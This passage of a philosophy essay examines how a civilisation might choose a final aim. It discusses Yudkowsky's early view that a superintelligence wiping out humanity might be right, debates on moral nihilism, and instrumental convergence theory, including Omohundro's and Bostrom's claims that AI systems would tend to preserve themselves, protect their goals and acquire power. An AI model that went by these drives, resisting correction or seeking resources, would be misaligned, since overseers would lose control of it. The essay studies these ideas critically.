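Under this argument, survival is useful only if it serves the unknown aim. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that greater minds might take humans apart for their atoms. He wrote that his commitment to creating such minds hardly changed as the probabilities of the darker possibilities varied between 0% and 90%. In a February 1999 post, Yudkowsky (1999) said he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because a product of evolution was unlikely to match the right thing to do.

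He also answered the warning that a greater intelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity is right, although we can't see why, or nothing is right, in which case building the intelligence is no worse than anything else. This leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity is wrong and the intelligence does it anyway, because premise 5 assumes that whoever knows what is right will do it.

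### What a blank mind would have to know

Nick Bostrom (1999), who was on the same mailing list, objected to Yudkowsky's argument. Even if the case where nothing matters cancels out, he argued, a mind can't work out what to do unless it already knows something about what is valuable. For all a wholly ignorant mind knows, it might be horribly bad for anyone to go looking for objective values. If it thinks the search is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, the expected value of searching is zero, the same as doing nothing.

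Yudkowsky had already given part of an answer. He thought the possibilities were not evenly balanced, because joy is more likely to be good than pain, and greater intelligence is more likely to lead to a good future. He compared a mind making choices to a heat engine, which needs a difference in temperature to run. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain where a blank mind would get these odds. People think joy is probably good because they have felt it and liked it. A mind that has never liked anything has no evidence either way, and if its designers supply the odds, they have already given it a rough set of values.

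A drafter already has views about what might be good. If she thinks understanding is more likely to be good than bad, she has some reason to propose that her civilisation seek it. Weighing possible aims by her confidence in them is a respectable method, but it starts from her own views.

Bostrom also disagreed with Yudkowsky about what makes a choice rational. He held that an agent is rational if and only if it maximises expected utility, where its present preferences determine what counts as utility. On this view, someone who has thought about the long-term consequences and still most wants to spend his life playing a video game is not irrational for ignoring the search for objective values. A mind with no preferences would have nothing to maximise, so no choice could be rational for it.

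### Why a mind with no aims would do the sum

Even if the calculation clearly favoured one option, a mind without aims would have no reason to begin it or to act on the answer. Yudkowsky (1999) did not think this was a problem at the time, and claimed in another post that he could write an artificial intelligence that worked without any initial goals. Its choices would follow from its reasoning, he said, and separate "goals" were just a peculiarity of how human minds are organised. Bostrom (1999) answered that intelligent behaviour is purposeful by definition. He gave the example of a cold, shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

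Their disagreement may have been partly about words. A machine can lack any component labelled "goal" and still do whatever its reasoning favours, because its builders designed it to. A truly blank mind would lack this disposition, whether or not we call it a goal.

Yudkowsky came to agree. In *Created Already in Motion* he retells a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a Tortoise accepts some of Euclid's premises but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further premise, that if the earlier ones are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts it and still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, because drawing a conclusion is something a mind does, and accepting more premises will not make it do so.

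The same gap separates belief from action. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes it is fuzzle to pull a toddler off the train tracks. The mind will do nothing unless it already has a mechanism that turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into movement. Korsgaard asks why anyone should care about facts about reasons, which exposes a similar gap in humans. But humans usually do care about something, whereas Yudkowsky later wrote that the blank mind is no more open to persuasion than a rock.

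He generalises the point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. About two to the trillionth power minds could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so any claim that all of them accept a given argument has that many chances to be false. He gives the physical example of a mind containing a transistor whose output turns positive when the mind agrees with an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and makes the output negative. Nothing in physics forbids such a mind, and its output would turn negative however good the argument was.

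Minds can also differ without any such sabotage. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one reasoner may conclude that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red, and another may put the chance at 2/7. Both can follow the rules of probability perfectly, because they began with different assumptions about the barrel. A mind with no such assumptions could not make any judgement, so removing them all would not produce a perfectly neutral judge.

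This seems to rule out justifying a final aim to every possible mind. The physical example supports this better than the counting argument does, because a claim about a vast number of cases can still be true of all of them, as it is true that no triangle has four sides. A constitutivist could object that the mind with the grey man inside has not followed the argument. But this only restricts the audience to minds that reason properly, and the constitutivist then has to explain what proper reasoning includes.

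Yudkowsky's essay is less of a threat to moral realism than one might expect. He concludes only that validity and worth cannot consist in persuading everyone. There could still be a truth about what is worth pursuing that some minds would never accept, just as someone could build a calculator that adds two and two to get five without casting doubt on arithmetic. A drafter therefore does not have to persuade the grey man before she proposes an aim to her neighbours.

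No real civilisation is as aimless as a rock, because its members already eat, quarrel and bring up children. The closest human equivalent to the blank mind may be people who have lost faith in every aim they know of but still want to do what is worth doing, if anything is. Yudkowsky's argument can persuade them, because this wish gives them a reason to do the calculation. But the wish is itself an aim, a maieutic end like Kate's before she settled on surgery, so these people do not start from nothing.

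### How Yudkowsky gave the argument up

Yudkowsky's own doubts began with a question he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. In 2000, he wondered whether some people would prefer an artificial intelligence not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could easily answer this from his premises, since if nothing is right, then it isn't right to respect people's wishes either. But people with such wishes would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that took their wishes into account. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning.

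Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that an artificial mind should look for an objective answer, but that its makers could also give it default goals in case there is none. Bostrom (1999) had suggested something similar. He reasoned that if there is an objective morality, a superintelligence with an unrestricted intellect would discover it even if its makers had started it off with respect for human rights. Starting with decent values would therefore do little harm if an objective answer exists, and would make a great difference if it does not.

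By January 2002 Yudkowsky was instead asking how evolution could have produced creatures that look for a meaning of life rather than being content with the goals they were born with. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that people cannot answer the question of life's meaning, or even be sure that it has no answer, until they understand where the question comes from.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he names two deeper mistakes. He had thought of utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life would contain none. But the argument works equally well if everything matters enormously and to the same degree, with every outcome having a utility of 100. Only differences in value affect a choice, and the zero on the scale is no more significant than the zero on a Celsius thermometer. This does not refute the cancelling step, but it shows that the step is not specific to meaninglessness.

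His other mistake was to treat "should" as a force that compels any mind that works out what it should do, and to assume that this force is what people mean by "right". Without this assumption, premise 5 fails. A greater intelligence might know exactly what humans mean by "right" and not care, or it might feel compelled to do something that no human would recognise as right.

Yudkowsky thought he had shown that he could ignore the possibility that nothing matters, so he never felt obliged to define "meaning" or "intelligence" carefully. A drafter who proposes that her civilisation pursue "whatever turns out to matter" risks the same error. Someone has to decide what would count as finding out what matters, which is hard to do without already taking a view about what could matter.

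### Whether the case where nothing matters cancels out

The first three premises do not depend on the others, and one can accept them without wanting to build a greater intelligence. Jacob Ross defends a more careful version of them in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006). He asks which theory to act on, which need not be the theory one thinks most probable. He compares theories by their probabilities and by what he calls their disparities. A theory's disparity is the value it gives the best option minus the average value it gives the others. If a theory values three options at 80, 50 and 20, its disparity is 80 minus 35, or 45.

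Nihilism, in the sense that no option is better or worse than any other, has no disparity. Ross calls such theories absolutely deflationary, and holds that we should reject them as a basis for action however probable they are. Other theories are only relatively deflationary, meaning that the choice matters less on them than on their rivals, and for these we have to compare both probabilities and disparities. Suppose a council is 90% confident in a view on which a seed vault is better than an observatory by 1 unit, and 10% confident in a view on which the observatory is better by 30. The less probable view should guide the choice, since 10% of 30 is 3 and 90% of 1 is only 0.9. (This assumes that the two views measure value in the same units, which is a problem of its own.)

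Now suppose the council is 99% confident in a view that values the observatory at 80 and the vault at 50, and gives the remaining 1% to nihilism. It compares the two by their expected choiceworthiness, which is the value of an option on each ethical view, weighted by one's confidence in that view and added up. If nihilism means that both options have the same value, *c*, the sums are:

- Observatory: 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × *c* = 79.2 + 0.01*c*
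- Vault: 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × *c* = 49.5 + 0.01*c*

The observatory wins by 29.7, whatever *c* is. If the council were 99% confident in nihilism instead, the gap would shrink to 0.3. The ranking stays the same as long as the council isn't certain of nihilism, so the young Yudkowsky was right to this extent.

However, nihilism may give the options no value at all, rather than the same value. Seven is neither heavier nor lighter than eight, but that doesn't mean they weigh the same, because numbers have no weight. If outcomes lack value in that way, there is no *c* to put into the sums. The observatory's total is then 79.2 plus 1% of something that doesn't exist, which is undefined rather than 79.2. The vault's total is undefined too, so the council can no longer rank the two options.

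William MacAskill (2013) calls this the infectiousness of nihilism, and argues in his paper of that name that it is a serious problem for the whole project of handling moral uncertainty by something like expected value. Reducing one's confidence in nihilism does not help, because one chance in a billion leaves the total just as undefined as one in a hundred. A confidence of exactly zero would solve the problem, but many philosophers think it irrational to be so sure. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, is sympathetic to a requirement called regularity, on which only logical truths and falsehoods may have a probability of one or zero. Nihilism seems to be neither, so regularity would rule out a confidence of zero.

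MacAskill finds that incomparability in general causes the same problem as nihilism. Suppose a council thinks there is a 1% chance that the loss of a language and the saving of a life have no common measure. Any sum that includes both then has an undefined term, even if the council is certain that both matter.

One could try to avoid this problem by leaving nihilism out and scaling up one's confidence in the other views until it adds up to 100%. This gives the observatory 80 and the vault 50. It seems harmless, since nobody makes a mistake by ignoring nihilism if nihilism is true. MacAskill says Ross's principle permits something like this, but objects that the principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to preference cycles.

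A cycle is easy to construct if one ignores every view that gives no answer to the choice at hand. Suppose a government could build an archive, a shelter or a telescope, and has equal confidence in three ethical views. Each view compares only two of the projects.

| | Archive or shelter? | Shelter or telescope? | Telescope or archive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | Archive | No answer | No answer |
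| View B | No answer | Shelter | No answer |
| View C | No answer | No answer | Telescope |
| Choice after setting aside views with no answer | Archive | Shelter | Telescope |

The government prefers the archive to the shelter, the shelter to the telescope, and the telescope to the archive. If it starts with plans for the telescope, it will pay a little each time to switch to the shelter, then to the archive, and then back to the telescope. It ends up with the project it started with and less money.

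The cycle would disappear if "no answer" meant "equally good", because nobody can consistently hold that the archive is better than the shelter while both are exactly as good as the telescope. So whether the simple argument works depends on the distinction between equal value and no value.

A defender of Ross could narrow the rule to set aside only views that give no answer to any possible choice. This would exclude total nihilism but keep views A, B and C in the calculation, so the rule would no longer produce this cycle. But the gaps in those three views would leave the totals undefined, so the narrower rule would not solve the problem of incomparability.

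Tarsney argues that rational agents must at least sometimes hedge between moral theories. He thinks the right way to combine theories depends on their content. One could argue on these lines that nihilism adds nothing to the total, while a view on which languages and lives are incomparable has to be treated differently. Ross has also returned to the subject, and USC Dornsife's list of his work in ethics (2026) includes a 2025 paper with Joe Horton, "Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference", and a 2026 handbook chapter on evaluative uncertainty.

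For someone drafting an aim, the infection looks more like a defect in the method of adding up than a reason to stop choosing. If we accepted it, nobody with the slightest doubt about whether anything matters could rank saving a city above burning it. It is much easier to believe that the rule needs an exception for nihilism. But feeling obviously right doesn't make an exception a principle, and the cycle shows how easily a reasonable-looking one goes wrong.

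### The wager on moral realism

People sometimes use the same reasoning to set aside the possibility that moral realism is false. Moral realism is the view that some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. The realist's wager is that if there are no such things then nothing matters, so we lose nothing by acting as if there are. Unlike the argument about nihilism, this one needs the extra premise that nothing can matter unless moral realism is true.

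The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the researcher Lukas Gloor both think things can matter without moral realism. A mother who stops believing in moral facts still wants her son's fever to go down, and she can still be wrong about which medicine will help. Subjectivists have their own account of why things are valuable, so they are not nihilists.

In the spirit of Carlsmith's objection, suppose a stranger offers a city a bet. If moral realism is true, the city's library will receive one extra book. If it is false, a painful plague will kill all of the city's million inhabitants. The wager gives the plague no weight, because the plague happens only if nothing matters. So the city should accept, even if it is 99% sure that moral realism is false. Nearly everyone would refuse, and a defender of the wager cannot explain the refusal by saying that painful deaths really are bad, because the deaths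 occur only if moral realism is false, and the defender holds that nothing is bad in that case.

The defender could instead make the weaker claim that things matter less if moral realism is false. This is more plausible, but then the possibility that realism is false still affects the decision. If a death counts for only a thousandth as much without realism, the plague is still equivalent to about a thousand deaths, against a 1% chance of a book. The city would need an exchange rate between what matters objectively and what matters only to its people, and at almost any rate it should refuse.

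Much of this disagreement is about what makes a choice rational. On Bostrom's account, preferences determine whether a choice is rational, and the city has preferences whether or not moral realism is true. Tarsney instead relies on a view that what rationality requires depends on the agent's beliefs about objective value, whatever the agent desires. Someone who thinks that only such beliefs can make a choice rational may have to accept the bet, since the book is the only thing at stake in the one case that counts. That seems to be a good reason to doubt that rationality depends only on those beliefs.

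Yudkowsky had relied on the same extra premise without noticing. He applied his calculation as if every outcome would be worth zero unless pure logic supplied an aim, so he gave no weight to Atkins's wish to stay alive. The default goals he proposed in September 2000 were meant for this case.

A drafter can therefore treat nihilism and the denial of moral realism differently. If nihilism is true, she makes no mistake by ignoring it, although she may not be able to state a general rule for ignoring it. If moral realism is false but people still care about things, her work is much the same. The case for increasing knowledge then depends on what her people would care about after reflection. She will have to find out which things they want for their own sake and which only as means.

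## Power and other means that serve almost any aim

A people who want to compose choral music and a people who want to map the stars need many of the same things. Both need enough food to spare some workers from the fields, peace with their neighbours, and a way to survive until the work is done. Convergent means are things that help with almost any final aim, such as survival, knowledge and resources. A civilisation can pursue them before it has settled on an aim. Their usefulness also makes them easy to mistake for the aim itself, though a few writers have argued that they can rightly be treated as the aim.

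### Why different aims need the same things

Much of the recent work on convergent means comes from people who wanted to predict how an artificial mind would behave without knowing its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

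In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone feels an urge to fill out a tax return, but doing so keeps most people out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

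Survival is the simplest case. An agent can usually do more for an aim that extends into the future by surviving to pursue it. For example, a people who care only about finishing a cathedral that will take three centuries must make sure that there are masons until it is finished.

Knowledge helps because it improves decisions. In the formal models that Bostrom mentions, the value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected value of an agent's best decision. Suppose a village has to dig a well in one of two fields and knows that only one has water, but has no idea which. A well that reaches water is worth 10 and a dry one is worth 0, so digging at random is worth 5 on average. A survey that reveals the right field raises this to 10, so the survey is worth 5. If the villagers will drink from the river whatever the survey finds, the survey is worth nothing to them.

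Resources and technology can serve even very limited aims. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have a reason to collect matter and energy from elsewhere, which it could use to defend the planet and to work out how to use the planet better. An agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever if doing so had no downside, because it could use them to keep checking that there were 32.

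Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final aims, because an agent is more likely to achieve an aim that it keeps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. A civilisation that gives up astronomy for music, for example, stops building telescopes, but it no longer wants to know about the stars, so it is not neglecting any aim that it has. Someone on Bostrom's side would reply that the astronomers had a reason to prevent the change before it happened.

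All of this has exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt, in Bostrom's example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may likewise have little use for knowledge of its own. Whether a technology is useful also depends on whose aims one considers. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reasons to oppose them.

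### Counting the outcomes that remain

A more mathematical argument for convergent means relies on counting the outcomes that each choice leaves open. Suppose some islanders can either keep their ships or break them up to build a great temple. Building the temple leaves them only that one future, while keeping the ships lets them choose later between founding a trading port, building an observatory across the bay and settling the next island.

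There are 24 ways to rank these four futures from best to worst (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and each future comes first in six of them. If every ranking is equally likely, there is a one in four chance (6/24) that the islanders' favourite future is the temple, and a three in four chance that it is one they can reach by keeping the ships.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this kind of reasoning by exchanging options within rankings. Swapping the temple with the observatory in any ranking that puts the temple first gives a ranking that favours keeping the ships. Each of the six rankings with the temple first gives a different ranking when swapped, so the rankings that favour the temple can't outnumber those that favour the ships. The 12 rankings that put the port or the settlement first also favour the ships.

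Their theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. In full:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

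Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's starting state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward it would collect by acting as well as possible from then on. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets just for its starting state, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

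The measure is simple for the islanders because they will stay in whichever future they reach. If the value of each future is a random number between 0 and 1, the average value is 1/2 for the temple and 3/4 for the best of three futures. Keeping the ships therefore gives them more power by this measure.

The theorems also explain why most aims favour staying alive. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, destruction is a single state it can never leave, while survival usually keeps many other states within reach. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding immediate capture by the ghosts is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

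### What the count leaves out

The islanders' three-in-four chance depends on their wanting something. If they are indifferent between all four futures, they lose nothing by breaking up the ships.

It also depends on giving the possible aims equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although some may be more likely than others. If the islanders are devout and there is an 80% chance that they want the temple most, they should probably build it.

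Even the number of outcomes depends partly on how we describe them. If we distinguish five kinds of temple, building leaves five futures open and keeping the ships leaves three. If all eight are equally likely to be the favourite, keeping the ships now leaves the favourite open only three times in eight. A drafter could fairly reply that the islanders don't care which kind of temple they build, but she would then be relying on what she knows about their aims.

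Gaining power can also be a detour. Suppose a traveller can take a north road to a junction that leads to three towns, or a shorter north-east road to a junction that leads to only two of them. The northern junction gives her more options, but if she is equally likely to want any of the three towns and wants to arrive soon, the north-east road is better two times in three. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a formal example with the same proportions. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal only a third of the time. A civilisation that spends a century building up its industry before it starts on its cathedral may have taken this kind of detour.

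### Gallow's criticism

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says he thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. He accuses its defenders of confusing what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first.

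He then asks what an agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, and that learning how much it likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. With a further assumption of symmetry, he proves that in any one-off decision the agent is just as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse.

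This is consistent with the count of the islanders' futures, which assumed that they could choose among them. If keeping the ships instead meant drifting into one of the three other futures by chance, each with a probability of a third, the islanders would have to compare the temple with the average of those three. On Gallow's assumptions this average is as likely to be worse than the temple as better, so the probability that keeping the ships is better falls from three in four to one in two. Having more possible futures helps only if somebody can later choose between them. This matters for a civilisation because a new technology may greatly multiply its possible futures without giving anyone that choice.

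Gallow does find three biases that hold even when an agent's desires are random. The agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance (this result needs a slightly stronger assumption about how the desires vary), to preserve its own desires in many simple decisions, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He illustrates the last with a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting.

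But the option that leaves an agent more choices later can also put its survival at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play, at least if it commits to a whole plan in advance. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous kind of convergence.

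These criticisms weaken predictions about unknown minds more than advice for a human civilisation, because nobody chooses a civilisation's aim at random. The aims people actually propose mostly involve living people, take a long time to achieve, and require food and some understanding of the world. A drafter can show that survival and resources help with these aims by examining each one, without counting possible worlds. However, her argument will then apply only to people who hold such aims, and a sect that wants humanity to die out peacefully and leave the planet to the animals would be right to ignore most of it.

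### Primary goods for a whole society

The idea that people with different aims want many of the same things is older than the work on AI. John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) lists health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth among them. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that primary goods resemble convergent means.

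MacAskill extends the idea to "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. His provisional list is:

- plenty of material goods
- scientific understanding and advanced technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the means to benefit from trade
- a very small risk of catastrophe

He wants these goods for the sake of viatopia, an intermediate society on track for an excellent future even if nobody yet knows what that future is.

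The list includes several forms of power but not power over other people, which seems right. Two neighbouring kingdoms can both become richer and better educated, but they can't both have the stronger army. Each may be right to think that military superiority would help with nearly anything it wants, but if both pursue it, they will spend a great deal and end up roughly where they started. Military superiority may therefore be a convergent means for each kingdom without being a good aim for the civilisation they both belong to.

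A society can also have these goods while most of its members go without. A rich empire may leave its peasants poor, and its rulers may keep much of their knowledge secret. Someone who cares about the peasants will want to know how wealth and knowledge are distributed, which can't be worked out from the empire's totals.

### When the means conflict

A list of useful things doesn't tell a civilisation how to trade one for another. Knowledge and technology can threaten survival, as research on deadly pathogens does. Coordination can too, because a government strong enough to prevent every war could also impose a ruinous policy on everybody at once.

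Bostrom describes a conflict of this kind in a note on why a world government might refuse to develop some technologies. A government unsure of its own stability may not want technologies that would help rebels, even if they also have good uses. It may also avoid making weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, because they could do great damage if the government collapsed. So the government has a reason not to learn things that would otherwise increase its power.

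People with different final aims can agree that all the means are useful and still disagree about which to give up. Suppose a new technology would double what a civilisation can do but has a 10% chance of destroying it. A people who want only to map as many stars as possible should accept it, because they can expect to map 1.8 times as many with it (0.9 × 2). A people who want only to keep singing their ancestral songs should reject it, because it wouldn't help them sing and has a 10% chance of ending the songs.

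MacAskill asks a similar question about AI, which is whether society should accelerate it to cure diseases and create abundance as fast as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Everything he mentions is useful for almost any aim, so usefulness alone cannot settle the question. Answering it requires some view about what these things are for, or at least about which losses would be permanent.

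### Power as the aim

A civilisation would not avoid the problem by making power its final aim, although philosophers such as Frankena have sometimes listed power among the things that are good in themselves, and some rulers clearly want it for its own sake. Power is a capacity to bring about outcomes, and a civilisation that wanted nothing else would have no outcome to bring about. To adapt Aristotle's example of the flute, it would be like someone who collected flutes and never wanted to hear music.

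In Gallow's game with the daily prizes, an agent that valued only its number of remaining choices would wait every day, and if the prizes never ran out, it would never get one. Waiting is usually sensible because a better prize may come, but an ordinary agent keeps its options open because it expects to use one of them. A civilisation devoted to power would likewise regard every cathedral, school and festival as a waste of resources unless it made the civilisation stronger.

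One could reply that people value power when they exercise it well. A climber enjoys being able to reach the summit, and would enjoy it less if a helicopter took her there. But she seems to value achievement or skill, which is closer to one of Schmidtz's demanding ends than to a store of general capacity, and she already has a specific aim in climbing that mountain.

### Whether intelligence brings its own aims

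Bostrom's other thesis in the same paper, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This conflicts with a more ambitious proposal, that an intelligent civilisation doesn't have to choose an aim because intelligence already has one. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. A superintelligence could equally use this skill to cure diseases, calculate the digits of pi or count the grains of sand on an island.

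Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't need Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. The thesis is also compatible with moral realism. Bostrom mentions Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning.

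Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He defends a narrower version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He argues that anyone who denies even this version must accept that there is some goal no intelligent system could effectively pursue. A rich human society would then be unable to achieve that goal however highly motivated it was, which contradicts everything we know about human nature.

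This last argument also applies to civilisations. If a great power decided to cover a continent with pyramids, its engineers' intelligence would not stop them from helping. Armstrong observes that scientists have ranged from humanitarians such as Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. A civilisation can therefore become much better at achieving its goals without adopting better ones. The thesis shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee a good goal, not that all goals are equally likely or equally good.

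### Land's case for making the means the end

The British philosopher Nick Land rejects orthogonality. In "Against Orthogonality", an essay quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he describes it as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He starts from his opponents' admission that advanced intelligence has some values of its own, above all the drives that Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Land concludes that these drives are the only real final aims, and he gives the highest place to intelligence that improves itself.

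His case relies on natural selection, and one can set it out as follows:

1. Every final aim found in nature began as a means to survival or reproduction and then grew beyond that use.
2. There is nowhere outside nature to look for other aims.
3. An intelligence that devotes itself to its own improvement will outcompete one that spends its resources on something else.
4. So the pursuit of anything else is unstable, and self-improving intelligence is the only aim that lasts.

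The third step is somewhat persuasive. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size. One reinvests everything it produces and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its output on music and grows by 2.7%. After a thousand years the first will be about 18 times as large as the second, and the second could be in danger if they are hostile to each other.

But the musicians could also reinvest everything now and compose later. This follows from the convergence Land himself relies on, since any patient agent with a distant aim has the same reason to improve itself as an agent that wants only improvement. Land's supporters can answer that the competition never ends, so the time for music never comes, but this is an empirical claim and may be false. Civilisations might run out of room to grow, defence might be much easier than conquest, or a treaty might hold. People already restrain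 competition when they stop companies from employing children.

The first step also helps Land less than it seems to. Even if people love music because something like it once helped their ancestors to survive, they may not now love it only as a means to survival. Schmidtz's account allows a final end to have this kind of history, as with Kate and her surgery.

Even if Land is right about who would win, he needs another argument to show that winning is worth wanting. When a weed crowds out every other plant on an island, nobody concludes that the island is better for it. If a civilisation of pure optimisers destroyed the musicians, we would learn only that the optimisers were stronger. As with Hume's tree, one can know every fact about the struggle and still ask which result to prefer.

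Land also regards a refusal to rethink one's aims as deliberate stupidity. This is his best argument, because it's strange to imagine a mind that understands everything else but never examines the goal it happens to have. Someone who believes in orthogonality can accept that most intelligent minds would examine their goals. But those minds would need some standard to judge their goals by, and if they start with different standards, they may end up with different goals. They might all decide to become more intelligent without any of them deciding that only intelligence matters.

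Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical essay, argues that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons". The complaint is fair if Land's only test of an aim is whether it prevails, because someone who accepts that test can regard losing any argument about what is good as irrelevant.

### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, uses physics to argue for a similar aim. Its founders drew on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that dissipate more of that energy. Living things do this well, and industrial civilisations do it on a much larger scale. The founders concluded that civilisation should follow this tendency by growing, spreading and using more energy.

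Suppose the physics is correct and matter tends to dissipate energy. If this tendency is irresistible, nobody needs to adopt it as an aim. If people can resist it, the fact that matter usually behaves this way gives them no reason to promote it. Water tends to run downhill, but engineers who build a dam are not making a mistake about water. Few accelerationists would prefer a forest fire to a living forest, although the fire dissipates energy much faster.

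They could say that they value civilisation for its complexity and intelligence, and that energy use only measures how far it has developed. Many people would find this view more attractive, but the claim that complexity and intelligence are valuable needs support from something other than thermodynamics.

### Taylor's intermediate view

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, does not adopt Land's position, but she thinks orthogonality is a bad metaphor because it implies that intelligence and aims vary independently. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she proposes that greater understanding can change a mind's aims without leading every mind to the same one. On her view, some of what a mind contains is partly belief and partly value, so minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same.

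Suppose an ancient people's highest aim was to keep human life in harmony with the crystal spheres that they believed carried the planets. Their descendants learn that there are no such spheres. They can't keep pursuing the old aim, because it no longer refers to anything, but astronomy doesn't determine what should replace it. One faction might take up the study of the sky, another might turn to music, and a third might decide that the aim had always been about good order in the state. Bostrom allows for something like this, noting that an agent might translate its old goal into new terms after changing its picture of the world. He treats this as a qualification to the idea that agents keep their aims, whereas Taylor thinks such cases count against separating aims from intelligence in the first place.

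It is hard to say how often new knowledge changes what an aim means. An aim such as counting grains of sand could probably keep its meaning through a great deal of scientific progress. But the aims people propose for civilisations tend to contain words like "flourishing", "humanity" and "understanding", whose meanings depend heavily on what people believe about minds and the world. If a drafter writes "increase knowledge", a civilisation that succeeds will probably come to mean something different by the phrase.

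## Testing survival, preservation and knowledge as ends in themselves

Power seems to be only a means, which leaves survival, preservation and knowledge as candidates for an ultimate aim. Survival and knowledge help with almost any aim, but they could still be worth pursuing for their own sake. Preservation is harder to mistake for a mere means, because keeping an old temple standing often costs more than it brings in. To judge these candidates, a drafter has to separate the value of each from the value of what it leads to, which she can do only in imagination.

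### Isolation, removal and saturation

Moore's isolation test, in which we imagine a thing existing alone, works well on money, since a universe containing only banknotes seems no better than an empty one. But it gives the wrong result for things that people value for their history. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People may value the dress for its own sake, but they do so because it was hers. In a universe containing only the dress, it would never have belonged to anyone, so the test removes the reason people value it.

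Philosophers distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its own properties, from noninstrumental value, which it has apart from its consequences. A final aim needs only noninstrumental value, so a thing can fail the isolation test and still be worth pursuing for its own sake.

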